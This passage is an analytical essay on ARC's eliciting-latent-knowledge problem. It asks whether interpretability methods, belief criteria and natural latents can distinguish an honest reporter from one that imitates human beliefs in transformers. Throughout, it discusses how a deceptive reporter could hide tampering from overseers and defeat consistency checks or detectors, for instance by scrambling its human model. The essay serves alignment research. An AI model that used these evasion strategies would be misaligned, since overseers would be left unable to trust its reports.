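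No rotation can do the same for D. In one case that fails, the base is the world where the diamond is gone and the camera is sound, and the source is the world where nothing has happened. Giving D its value from the source should produce a hidden theft, which requires h₁ + h₂ to exceed 1.8, but the sum never exceeds 1.35 for a swap along any direction. Allowing only rotations therefore favours T over D.

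The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find good maps, using reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. On the task of comparing pairs, rotations failed in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. They even reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

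The same result held in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the variable recorded the order in which the names recurred. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on randomly weighted models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a network that solves the task.

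The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The score for rotations rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This seems to favour rotations, but Sutter and colleagues said they couldn't turn that intuition into a formal argument. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

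### Can generalization tell real variables from invented ones?

One reply is that a map should fail on new kinds of input if the variable comes from the map and not from the activations. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when their nonlinear map scored poorly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Its earlier success must have depended on the particular names.

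*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that causal abstraction isn't enough by itself and gives generalization a larger role. It suggests that the principles that describe a task concisely may resemble those an effective learner uses to generalize. It also warns that the right restriction on maps may vary by system and task, so rotations could be right for one network but not another.

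For eliciting latent knowledge, this test has the same weakness as training a reporter on easy episodes. People can check a map only on episodes they understand, so the map could pass every available test and still fail on a theft too sophisticated for them to follow.

A similar problem arose earlier with probes. A powerful enough probe can compute a property itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has computed. Sutter and colleagues describe several responses to this problem, such as checking how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels, or measuring its accuracy against its complexity. None of these responses settled how complex a probe should be. More recently, *Parasite Features* (2026) examines how learned maps can achieve causal abstraction through spurious pathways.

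### Many algorithms for one network

Restricting the map reduces the number of algorithms that fit a network, but many may still fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation (identifiability). They studied networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. That is the variable D in the vault. They explained it in two ways:

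- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answer without the rest. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 explanations in all.
- They tried two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

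The disagreement can be about a variable that matters. One way to compute D is "G or T, but not both", which uses "gone and tampered with", the hidden theft, as an intermediate step. Another is "G without T, or T without G", which doesn't use that step. If both fit the same network, we can't tell from the criteria whether the network represents the hidden theft while computing its answer. Rotations don't cause this problem, because Méloux and colleagues matched variables to whole neurons.

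As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 with interventions. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation with interventions, and none did with circuits. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

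These networks are far simpler than a transformer, and a predictor that has to forecast everything in a vault is more constrained than a network that computes one logic function. The drop with extra functions suggests that the added constraints could help. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this difference but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models must show why.

They also consider the reply that explanations need not be unique. If two algorithms both predict what a network does and let people control it, an engineer can use either. This seems right for many purposes, but for a reporter it works only if the competing explanations give the same answer about the diamond. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation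 to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### ARC's warning

Christiano and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2021, when they briefly compared their problem with mechanistic interpretability. They write that if a single neuron represents whether the diamond is there, people can find it by inspecting neurons or by training a reporter that favours simple answers. But people might instead find a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues suggest ruling this out by looking at how the neuron relates to others.

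Interchange interventions could separate variables that a probe confuses. Suppose a researcher swaps the activations that supposedly encode G. The forecast video should change if the camera is working properly, but not if a photograph is hanging in front of the lens. Swapping the activations that encode what a human will believe after watching the video should leave the forecast unchanged in both cases, at least until the human acts on the belief. Swapping the ones that encode what the screen will show should change it in both. People can work out all these results because the tampering is obvious, but a variable that means "gone, by a method people know about" would also pass the test.

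Cases are harder when a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's activations, and hardest when that function takes longer to describe than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can then "make up" the structure that evaluators are looking for. This happened with the language models with random weights, where the map scored perfectly but computed almost all of the variable itself.

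Christiano and colleagues expect people to choose between interpretations by checking whether readings of different parts of the model agree, and by judging which reading is least likely to have invented its concepts. They point out that such judgements amount to regularizing the reporter. Anyone who could define these judgements fully could use them to train a reporter or to automate interpretability, and either would be a plausible solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard interpretability and training a reporter as closely related approaches.

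The most obvious check of this kind is to limit the complexity of the map. A rotation can compute very little, so most of what it finds must already be in the network. But the limit is also an assumption about how the predictor stores variables. In the tiny network, rotations favoured T over D only because the network kept G and T in separate directions. If a network kept G and D in separate directions instead, the result would be reversed, and a researcher who allowed only rotations would miss T even though the network had enough information to compute it.

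Interpretability researchers can defend such an assumption with evidence about the networks people train. That evidence doesn't meet ARC's worst-case standard, because a breaker can choose a predictor that stores the diamond's location in a form just beyond the limit. The carried 1 may already be stored in such a form, since rotations barely recover it in Llama and don't recover it in Gemma. A more powerful map might recover it, but that wouldn't show whether the variable was already there.

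## What does it mean for such a predictor to know something?

ARC's counterexamples need a predictor that knows its reporter's answer is wrong. In a Bayes net, knowing that the diamond is gone can mean giving a high probability to one value of a node. A transformer has no such node, so a breaker who claims that its reporter left out something the transformer knew has to define that knowledge another way.

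### ARC's criteria

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until the problem is solved. They use informal signs instead. Suppose a reporter gives answer A to a question about some fact Z, when a different answer, A′, would have been better. The rules of the builder-breaker game already require a concrete question, a plainly wrong answer and a model that understands the words. The case that the model knew A′ was better is strong if the following also hold:

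- Z has observable effects that humans roughly understand.
- The model would answer correctly where people can judge Z for themselves.
- Z matters to the loss, so that different outputs would do well if Z were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and the model gets a lower loss because of that correlation.
- On this particular input, the same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would get if A were the better answer.

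None of these conditions is necessary, and a builder may still argue that a model which meets them all didn't really know. People therefore have to judge whether a model knows something. Christiano and colleagues accepted this because the failures they had found so far were unambiguous.

The main difference between knowledge and mere correlation is that knowledge lowers the loss. A wide layer with random weights contains directions from which many facts can be read, but they don't lower the model's loss. The feature could be a direction, a point on a curve, or a pattern across several layers and token positions, and doesn't have to be a node.

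The last criterion has an awkward consequence in the vault. Take the stronger version of the three-variable example, where the predictor sets both P(G) (the diamond is gone) and P(T) (someone has tampered with the camera) at 0.99. The predictor then gives a 99% chance that the video will show a diamond. In a hidden theft the video does show one, so the penalty is 0.01. If the diamond were gone but nobody had tampered with the camera, the penalty for the same forecast would be 4.6. The predictor's estimate of T therefore gives it a much lower loss, and by these criteria it knows about the tampering. But if the thief had tampered with the camera and left the diamond alone, the video would look the same and the penalty would still be 0.01, so the estimate of G does not reduce the predictor's loss on this input.

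So the criteria support "it knows the camera is misleading" better than "it knows the diamond is gone". This doesn't refute the counterexample, since the criteria aren't necessary conditions and a question about the camera would be enough to expose the plan. To support the stronger claim, a breaker can add footage that depends on G. In one of ARC's stories, the robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. To predict correctly what the camera shows through the tear, the predictor has to be right about whether the diamond is there.

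### Where the criteria become vague

The phrase "some feature of the computation" doesn't specify how complicated a feature can be. In the two-dimensional diamond example, a test that missed the hidden theft could detect it once the cut-off was moved. If any function of the activations counts as a feature, even one that does the inference itself, then a feature for G exists whenever the activations differ between worlds where the diamond is gone and worlds where it is there. The requirement that the correlation lowers the loss should exclude such functions, but checking it means changing the activations and seeing how the forecast changes, which brings back all the difficulties of causal tests.

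A predictor may also represent the same fact differently in different contexts. Suppose it represents a missing diamond along one direction in daytime footage and along another at night. Neither direction is robustly correlated with G, but the rule "read the first by day and the second by night" is. With two contexts, the rule seems to describe something about the predictor, but with ten thousand, one for each kind of theft, it may only be a researcher's list, and the predictor may have ten thousand separate heuristics and no general conclusion about the diamond. Requiring a robust correlation doesn't settle where to draw the line. It would help to know whether later layers treat the directions alike. If both lead to the same forecast of the owner's reaction, for example, the predictor has grouped them itself.

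### An argument that distributed networks have no beliefs

Philosophers argued over a similar question long before transformers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, defended a conditional claim: if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether it does. The argument runs as follows:

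1. Ordinary psychology treats beliefs as states with meanings, which a person can gain or lose one at a time and which can separately cause other beliefs and actions.
2. In some networks, no separate part or state represents any single proposition.
3. If the best psychological model of human belief is a network like this, then nothing in people fits the description in step 1.
4. In that case beliefs don't exist, just as caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, doesn't exist.

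For the first premise, they imagine Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to ordinary psychology, there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, even if he has held both for years.

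For the second premise, they trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output to classify sixteen propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data. Every classification used many of the same weights, and they thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition had played a part. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks trained on identical data also end up with different weights if their starting weights differ.

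The third step applies only if the network is a model of psychology itself. If it instead implements a more structured scheme, as Hinton and colleagues thought distributed representations could, the beliefs may exist at the level of that scheme. The fourth step depends on how different the new theory is from the old one. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that the planets didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that it is a judgement call whether a new theory corrects our view of something or shows that it doesn't exist.

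### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is that such networks may store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out and that it would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show it was likely. There is now some evidence for it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some related answers changed too, such as advice on where to fly to see the tower. But the edit was fragile and fell some way short of changing a single belief. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model still didn't name the Eiffel Tower.

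Other critics identified a belief with the pattern of activity that a proposition produces. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, whereas an activity pattern lasts only while the network is processing the relevant input. This is a fair point about long-standing beliefs, but it matters less for eliciting latent knowledge, because the conclusion that this diamond is gone has to exist only while the predictor is working on this episode. Chalmers makes the same distinction, in which a network's active judgements would be in its activations and its standing beliefs in its weights. The vault predictor's general knowledge that certain memory reads corrupt the camera feed would be a standing belief.

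Critics then proposed that a standing belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a network's dispositions can't be active separately, because the same weights underlie all of them. If so, Clouseau's belief about the hotel could not be active while his belief about the train was inactive.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They conclude from the lack of a separate part for each proposition that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which they don't argue for. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. Egan also reports that Forster and Saidel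 built a small distributed network in which one representation could be added or deleted by itself, although it was spread over the network.

Haybron's 2000 distinction between distribution and superposition bears directly on transformers. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored information comes from superposition, not distribution. This seems right, because if each proposition had its own large group of weights, the storage would be distributed, but one proposition could still affect behaviour without another. The problem arises when propositions share weights, though Haybron argues that even this doesn't undermine such explanations.

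Egan's reply seems to me the strongest of these, and it provides more than ARC needs. ARC's criteria require a feature that tracks the diamond and improves the forecast, but they don't require that the predictor could lose this one conclusion and keep all the others. Only the question about Clouseau still matters from the 1990 argument, and in a transformer it is partly an experimental question. Researchers can alter the activations that seem to encode one conclusion and see whether the forecast changes while the other conclusions stay fixed.

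### Standards for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** What a probe reads from the representation should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence.** The readings should roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
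- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation should work across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

They argue that accuracy and coherence are too weak by themselves. Accuracy can be tested only on claims whose answers are settled, and on those claims "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners". Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even if nobody knows which. But many properties other than truth are coherent too.

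The human simulator's answers are coherent, because they come from a proper Bayes net, and accurate wherever humans can check. A good model of human opinion would also work across subjects. This account of knowledge can therefore separate the two reporters only by whether the predictor uses what they report. The predictor doesn't need a human's opinion of the finished video to forecast the video.

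Uniformity fits ARC's purpose less well. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt it partly because a representation isn't helpful to people who can't find or read it. They cite weak evidence that current models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. By this standard, a predictor that encoded each kind of theft differently would have something less like a belief. But it could still use those encodings to produce a misleading video, and ARC wants a reporter whose answers would reveal that the video is misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that better methods might recover a kind of uniformity, for example by predicting which layer to read for a given sentence.

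Chalmers's own proposal concerns propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. He groups theories of what a state represents under information principles, which are based on what the state correlates with, and use principles, which are based on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Many philosophers think neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. ARC's criteria combine the two by requiring both a correlation with the fact and a benefit from that correlation.

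Chalmers also requires identifying the system's attitude toward a proposition, which the other standards mostly omit. A system can believe that a diamond is gone, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. This matters in the vault because most of the thefts the predictor represents belong to plans that the AI will never carry out. The reporter has to answer "if you took these actions, the diamond would be gone". A monitor that detected only the content "diamond gone" would raise an alarm whenever the search evaluated and rejected a bad plan.

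Knowing something in this sense doesn't require storing it as a sentence. Chalmers counts a mouse's map of its surroundings, and even a thermostat's state, as generalized attitudes, so a transformer could have such attitudes without storing separate propositions. He calls them "generalized" to avoid deciding whether AI systems have minds, and ARC's problem doesn't depend on whether they do.

### Is there a correct translation?

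Even if the predictor knows something, an honest reporter has to put it into human terms. ARC's working idea was to route the translation through reality. Let a map the predictor's state to the state of the world that it corresponds to, and let b map a state of the world to values of the human's nodes. The direct translator then computes

human's nodes = b(a(predictor's state))

Neither map has a definition. A Bayes net gives the probabilities that connect its nodes, but those probabilities don't specify that the 38th node is about a diamond.

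This is close to what Chalmers describes as the most popular theory of mental content. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Someone there could be just like someone here and still mean something else by "water". If the same is true of a predictor, its activations alone may not determine what they represent, and a reporter may depend on facts about the world the predictor was trained in. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter those facts or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which lose little in practice.

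The map b can also fail because human concepts may not match anything. ARC considers an AI that knows about viruses and humans who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI shouldn't say that, because the poisoner only imitated the pattern. ARC admits that the boundaries are fuzzy and wouldn't accept a case about miasma as a counterexample.

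A chair is an easier case, because an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields should still identify this as the chair you sat on a minute ago. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, "nothing happened to it" is plainly the wrong explanation for why it looks the same. ARC cares less about whether "same chair" is strictly true than about why the chair looks the same. This makes the translation better defined, because the translation has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from explanations in which someone has worked to preserve appearances.

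Christiano and colleagues list the pointers problem, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth described in 2020, among the closest earlier versions of their own problem. What people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, such as whether the diamond is safe, and not just on what they observe. An AI's model may have entirely different variables. Wentworth asked which functions of which variables in the AI's model, or in the world, correspond to the human variables, and allowed that some may have no counterpart.

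### Natural latents

In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell proved that a translation must exist under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns two agents who assign the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different hidden, or latent, variables. In the simplest case there are two observations, X₁ and X₂. One agent's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

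- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Anyone who sees only X₁ can work out Λ, and so can anyone who sees only X₂.

If the other agent's latent variable M also satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of M. By redundancy, Λ can be computed from X₁ and also from X₂, and the two results always agree. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary, so Λ can take only one value for each value of M. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, and showed that without further assumptions no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

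Suppose two working cameras photograph the pedestal. Each image shows whether the diamond is there, along with its own random speckle. "The diamond is there" is a natural latent because either image reveals it and the speckles are unrelated. Now suppose a predictor uses a variable M that is 1 or 4 if the diamond is there and 2 or 3 if it is gone, where the choice within each pair records the speckle in the first image. M also mediates between the images, meaning that once M is known, neither image helps predict the other. Its translation is "present if M is 1 or 4". Any M that mediates must have such a translation, because if one value could occur both with and without the diamond, the predictor could still use one image to learn about the other.

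The theorem is about probability distributions, so superposition doesn't affect it as long as no information is lost. M could be a vector with thousands of overlapping features, and Λ would still be a function of it. But the proof shows only that this function exists, not how to find it, and the function might be too long to learn or too slow to run.

The conditions require M to capture everything that connects the observations. They can also fail in a transformer because the activations at one token position may not capture all of this, since attention can use information from earlier tokens.

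A hidden theft breaks the conditions regardless of the predictor's architecture. If the thief feeds a false picture to both cameras, you can't tell from either image whether the diamond is gone, so G isn't redundant. The natural latent is then "the images show a diamond", and a reporter shouldn't report only that. The predictor and the human also have to agree about the observations, but they disagree in the three-variable example, where the predictor gives the video a 70% chance of showing a diamond and the human gives it 50.5%.

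X₁ and X₂ could instead be parts of the room, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light reflected from it. A missing diamond changes both, so G would again be close to a natural latent. But the human and the predictor would then have to agree about parts of the room that no sensor records, and training rewards the predictor only for forecasting what the camera shows.

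## Which counterexamples hold for a predictor without discrete variables?

Six of the strategies in ARC's report evaluate a reporter only by its answers, size or speed, so a builder could try all six on a transformer. But ARC's counterexamples to them compare a Bayes net for the predictor with one for the human. Some of these counterexamples depend mainly on the human's net and apply directly to a transformer. Others depend on how hard it is to translate the predictor's concepts into the human's, and that difficulty may be quite different when the predictor stores facts as overlapping patterns.

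### Better labels

A human simulator does as well in training as the direct translator if it gets every label right, so a builder can look for labels that the simulator would get wrong. The simplest way is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator bases a plan on number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer mislabels this episode.

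The breaker answers with a reporter that does the best inference it can using human concepts. It checks all hundred vulnerabilities, finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. It still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The Bayes net here separates what a human knows from how thoroughly they search that knowledge, so a reporter can search better without knowing more. This separation is an assumption about people and hardly depends on the predictor's form. The reporter needs only the actions and the video, which a transformer takes in or produces as tokens, so the counterexample also holds for a transformer.

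One step in the argument is a little weaker for a transformer. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor foresees a clean video after a hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a good enough search through human concepts would find it too. But a transformer might have learned from many examples that plans of a certain kind leave a clean video, without working out which vulnerability they exploit. The search could then miss tampering that the predictor recognised, and the operator's labels would favour the direct translator.

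Another strategy for getting better labels is to have AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned. This fails if gradient descent can find some knowledge with much less computation than science needs. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A reporter could then use the best model that people and their assistants can reach within the computing budget and still miss an attack based on something only the predictor has learned.

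This argument uses almost nothing about the predictor's Bayes net except that gradient descent found it. The argument seems somewhat stronger for a transformer. A Bayes net's knowledge comes in pieces, such as a variable or an entry in a table, and a scientist could test each piece as a hypothesis. A transformer's weights don't divide up this way, so the scientist would have to find the pieces first.

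People could also adopt the best model directly, without doing the science first. A proposal called imitative generalization searches possible changes to the human's Bayes net for the one that lets people predict videos best, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. People then use the new net to operate the vault and label what happened. The breaker replies that the best net may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, or may keep the old names but change what they mean. People would then predict the video well but couldn't say whether the diamond was there.

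The Bayes-net picture matters more here because it gives human knowledge and the predictor's knowledge the same form, so people can adopt one in place of the other. The best model for a transformer is a set of unlabeled weights. People would therefore face the breaker's problem from the start, even if the model used familiar concepts. But a missing label is easier to fix than a missing concept. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that we live in, and think the correct match between the code and ordinary objects might be obvious once someone found it. The difficulty of finding that match depends largely on the length of its description.

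### The cost of a translation

That length also determines whether a complexity penalty would work. The penalty should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a description of how the predictor represents the concepts in the question, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning to answer even one question.

In ARC's counterexample, the human's net has a fixed size while the predictor's can keep growing. A predictor might describe a room in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. With each step, the answer to "How many people are in the room?" becomes a longer function of the predictor's nodes, until the translation is more complex than the human model. Christiano and colleagues say that this example isn't particularly realistic, and that the growth couldn't continue forever because the physical world has finite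 complexity.

A larger transformer is not always harder to translate, although the argument assumes that a larger predictor is. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and "the diamond is gone" is one direction in it, the translator computes w·h + b, which takes 4,096 weights and one constant. A human simulator that needs a billion parameters to model a human would be about 244,000 times as large. Doubling the width of the residual stream only doubles the translator's size, and storing more facts at the same width doesn't increase it.

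The translator would be smaller still if the fact had its own unit, because it would need only one weight, one constant and the unit's number. This difference disappears under the penalty in ARC's pseudocode, which measures complexity by adding up the squares of the reporter's weights. A direction of length 1 has a penalty of 1 whether it lies along a single coordinate or is spread evenly over all 4,096, because in the second case each weight is 1/64.

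All this assumes that the fact has a direction. The idea that networks represent many of their variables this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, questions how far one can rely on it. If the fact is a more complicated function of the activations, the translator grows:

| How the predictor stores "the diamond is gone" | Numbers the translator needs |
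|---|---|
| One unit | 3 |
| One direction | 4,097 |
| A pattern that takes 100 ReLU units to read | 409,801 |
| A separate direction for each of 10,000 kinds of theft | About 41 million |
| A function of every combination of three among 2,000 features | About 1.34 billion |

The figure for 10,000 kinds of theft leaves out the rule for choosing between the directions. Every row except the first describes a distributed representation, but only the translator in the last row is larger than the billion-parameter human model. A fact can be distributed and still be simple to read, while ARC's argument works only if the fact is complicated to read. The counterexample therefore holds for facts that are long functions of many features, but is weak for facts that have their own directions.

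The same comparison determines whether several of ARC's later counterexamples hold. *ELK prize results* describes the main types of strategy among the 197 entries to ARC's contest. Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, because a human simulator gives the same answers for any two worlds that look the same on video. The breaker's reporter avoids this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds a human would consider possible. Other contestants looked for signs that a reporter contains a model of a human, and the breaker replied that the reporter could scramble the model beyond recognition. ARC argues that both bad reporters would need less computation than direct translation whenever human simulation needs much less. If the predictor represents the fact as a single direction, that condition fails, unless the reporter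 can get its model of a human without extra computation.

### The Game of Life

ARC's Game of Life example is a precise case where the direct translator needs more information than a human simulator. The people in the example know objects only by a few properties. Object D, for instance, has a size of 5, moves diagonally, and comes out of regions of random activity on 2% of steps. A human simulator needs only these properties, but the direct translator needs the exact pattern of live and dead cells that makes up a D, because the predictor represents the world cell by cell.

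The difference is trivial for an object of five cells, but a pattern that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells can take a million bits to write down, while its size takes only about 20. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern and the human model grows more slowly, so the translator may be more complex for large enough objects. It may also be slower, because it must check every cell. They assume that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the time needed for human inference grows more slowly than the number of cells.

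This predictor is about as discrete as possible, since every cell has its own variable at a known address. Translation still takes a lot of computation, because nothing in the predictor corresponds to a whole object. The predictor keeps a list of complete histories and can predict without identifying a D.

A trained network with limited computing power would probably learn to recognise a D, because the same objects keep appearing and each moves in a predictable way. The million-bit pattern would then already be in the network's weights, and the translator would need only the direction that records "there is a D here". This is some reason to expect a simpler translator for transformers than for ARC's cell-by-cell predictor. However, this depends on the network learning the objects that people care about, and a different set of patterns might be just as useful for prediction.

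### Computing time

A builder could penalise the reporter's computing time instead of its size. The human simulator has to do inference in the whole human model, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. ARC's counterexample is again a very large predictor. If its net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require the translator to look at a very large number of them.

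The human simulator could avoid this growing computation only if the training questions required little inference. Some inference problems, such as recovering the original text of an encrypted message, are so hard that neither reporter could solve them. The builder would need questions that are hard to answer by inference but easy for a reporter with access to the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out designing such a dataset, and they considered this strategy much more promising than the earlier ones.

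For a transformer, the counterexample is weaker still. Reading one direction takes about 8,200 arithmetic operations, while a billion-parameter model of a human takes about two billion for each token it processes. The amount the translator might have to read is also limited. In a model with 32 layers and 1,000 token positions, the residual stream contains about 131 million numbers, and a reporter could compute a weighted sum of them all in about 262 million operations.

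The limit rises with larger models and longer videos, so it gives no guarantee that holds at every scale. The reporter may also have to do more than take a weighted sum. For example, it may have to search for the set of overlapping features that best explains the activations. But if reading the fact took a very long calculation, it would be doubtful that the predictor knew it.

### When the predictor already models people

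These comparisons assume that the human simulator must supply its own model of a human. A language model trained on human writing already contains much of such a model, and a reporter attached to it could reuse that part. Christiano and colleagues call this weight sharing and consider it almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. They leave it out of their main counterexamples because a reporter that models humans by itself is a simpler threat that doesn't depend on what the predictor has learned. They also expect this simpler threat to remain even if reuse is prevented.

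Weight sharing can change the result for a transformer. Suppose the predictor has one direction for "the diamond is gone" and another for "a human would think the diamond is gone". A reporter needs 4,097 numbers to read either direction, so penalties for size and time no longer favour one reporter over the other.

The predictor may not have the second direction, because it can forecast a video without working out what someone would conclude from it. It is more likely to have one if its training footage shows guards reacting to their monitors, or if it has to predict what people write about events they have misunderstood. It might also be able to model human beliefs but not have done so for this video. The reporter would then have to pass a description of the video to the part of the network that models people. If a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix were enough to do this, the human simulator would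 need about 17 million numbers instead of a billion. A translator that reads one direction would still be far smaller than the simulator, but one that needs 10,000 directions would now be larger.

Weight sharing therefore strengthens the counterexamples to penalties for size and time, and it seems a more serious problem for language models than for an imagined Bayes net about diamonds. It is also hard to remove, because the direct translator is small and fast only when the predictor's layers do most of its computation. The human simulator benefits in the same way. Christiano and colleagues warn, in discussing errors in the labels, that a reporter which learns quickly by sharing the predictor's parameters might be biased towards imitating humans.

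### Consistency across inputs

The remaining strategy compares a reporter's answers on many inputs. A human simulator chooses the most convincing answer for each input separately, so its answers may form odd patterns across inputs.

Christiano and colleagues work out one such pattern in their version of the memory-reads example, where the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and the predictor and the human put tampering at 49% and 1%. Suppose a researcher samples many possible futures from the predictor and asks the reporter about each one. The two reporters would give these totals:

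| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The video shows a diamond in about half of the futures. For the human simulator, tampering and a successful defence explain this equally well, so it reports each of them in half of those cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. (Christiano and colleagues give a figure of 0.5% for both, apparently among the futures in which the video shows a diamond.) The direct translator's reports don't have this negative correlation, because the two events are independent in the predictor's model. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for this kind of correlation.

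The hope is that giving consistent false answers across many inputs would take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the verifier asked the other.

In ARC's counterexample, the bad reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that would expose it, and changes some answers to cancel them. This requires information about where the human's predictions are wrong. Running the predictor many times would reveal these errors but would take a lot of compute. If the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human's net, a model only twice the size of the human's net might reveal enough of them with little compute. Christiano and colleagues say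 this argument is far from conclusive.

The bad reporter's advantage again depends on the predictor being enormous and taking a lot of computation to translate. If the predictor represents the fact as a single direction, faking consistency takes more computation than reading that direction, so this part of the counterexample weakens.

But a transformer creates a different problem, because the direct translator may fail the checks. A Bayes net with exact inference gives a coherent joint distribution over all its variables, but the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained tended to track each part of the world separately. In the three-variable vault, this would give a 12% probability to the impossible world where the diamond is gone but a working camera still shows it. A human would mark that as inconsistent, so the checks would penalise the direct translator for accurately reporting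 the predictor's shortcut. The human simulator would pass because it does proper inference in a coherent model. If the predictor recomputed the joint probability from the evidence, the direct translator would pass only if it read that result too.

### Are trained networks as messy as ARC feared?

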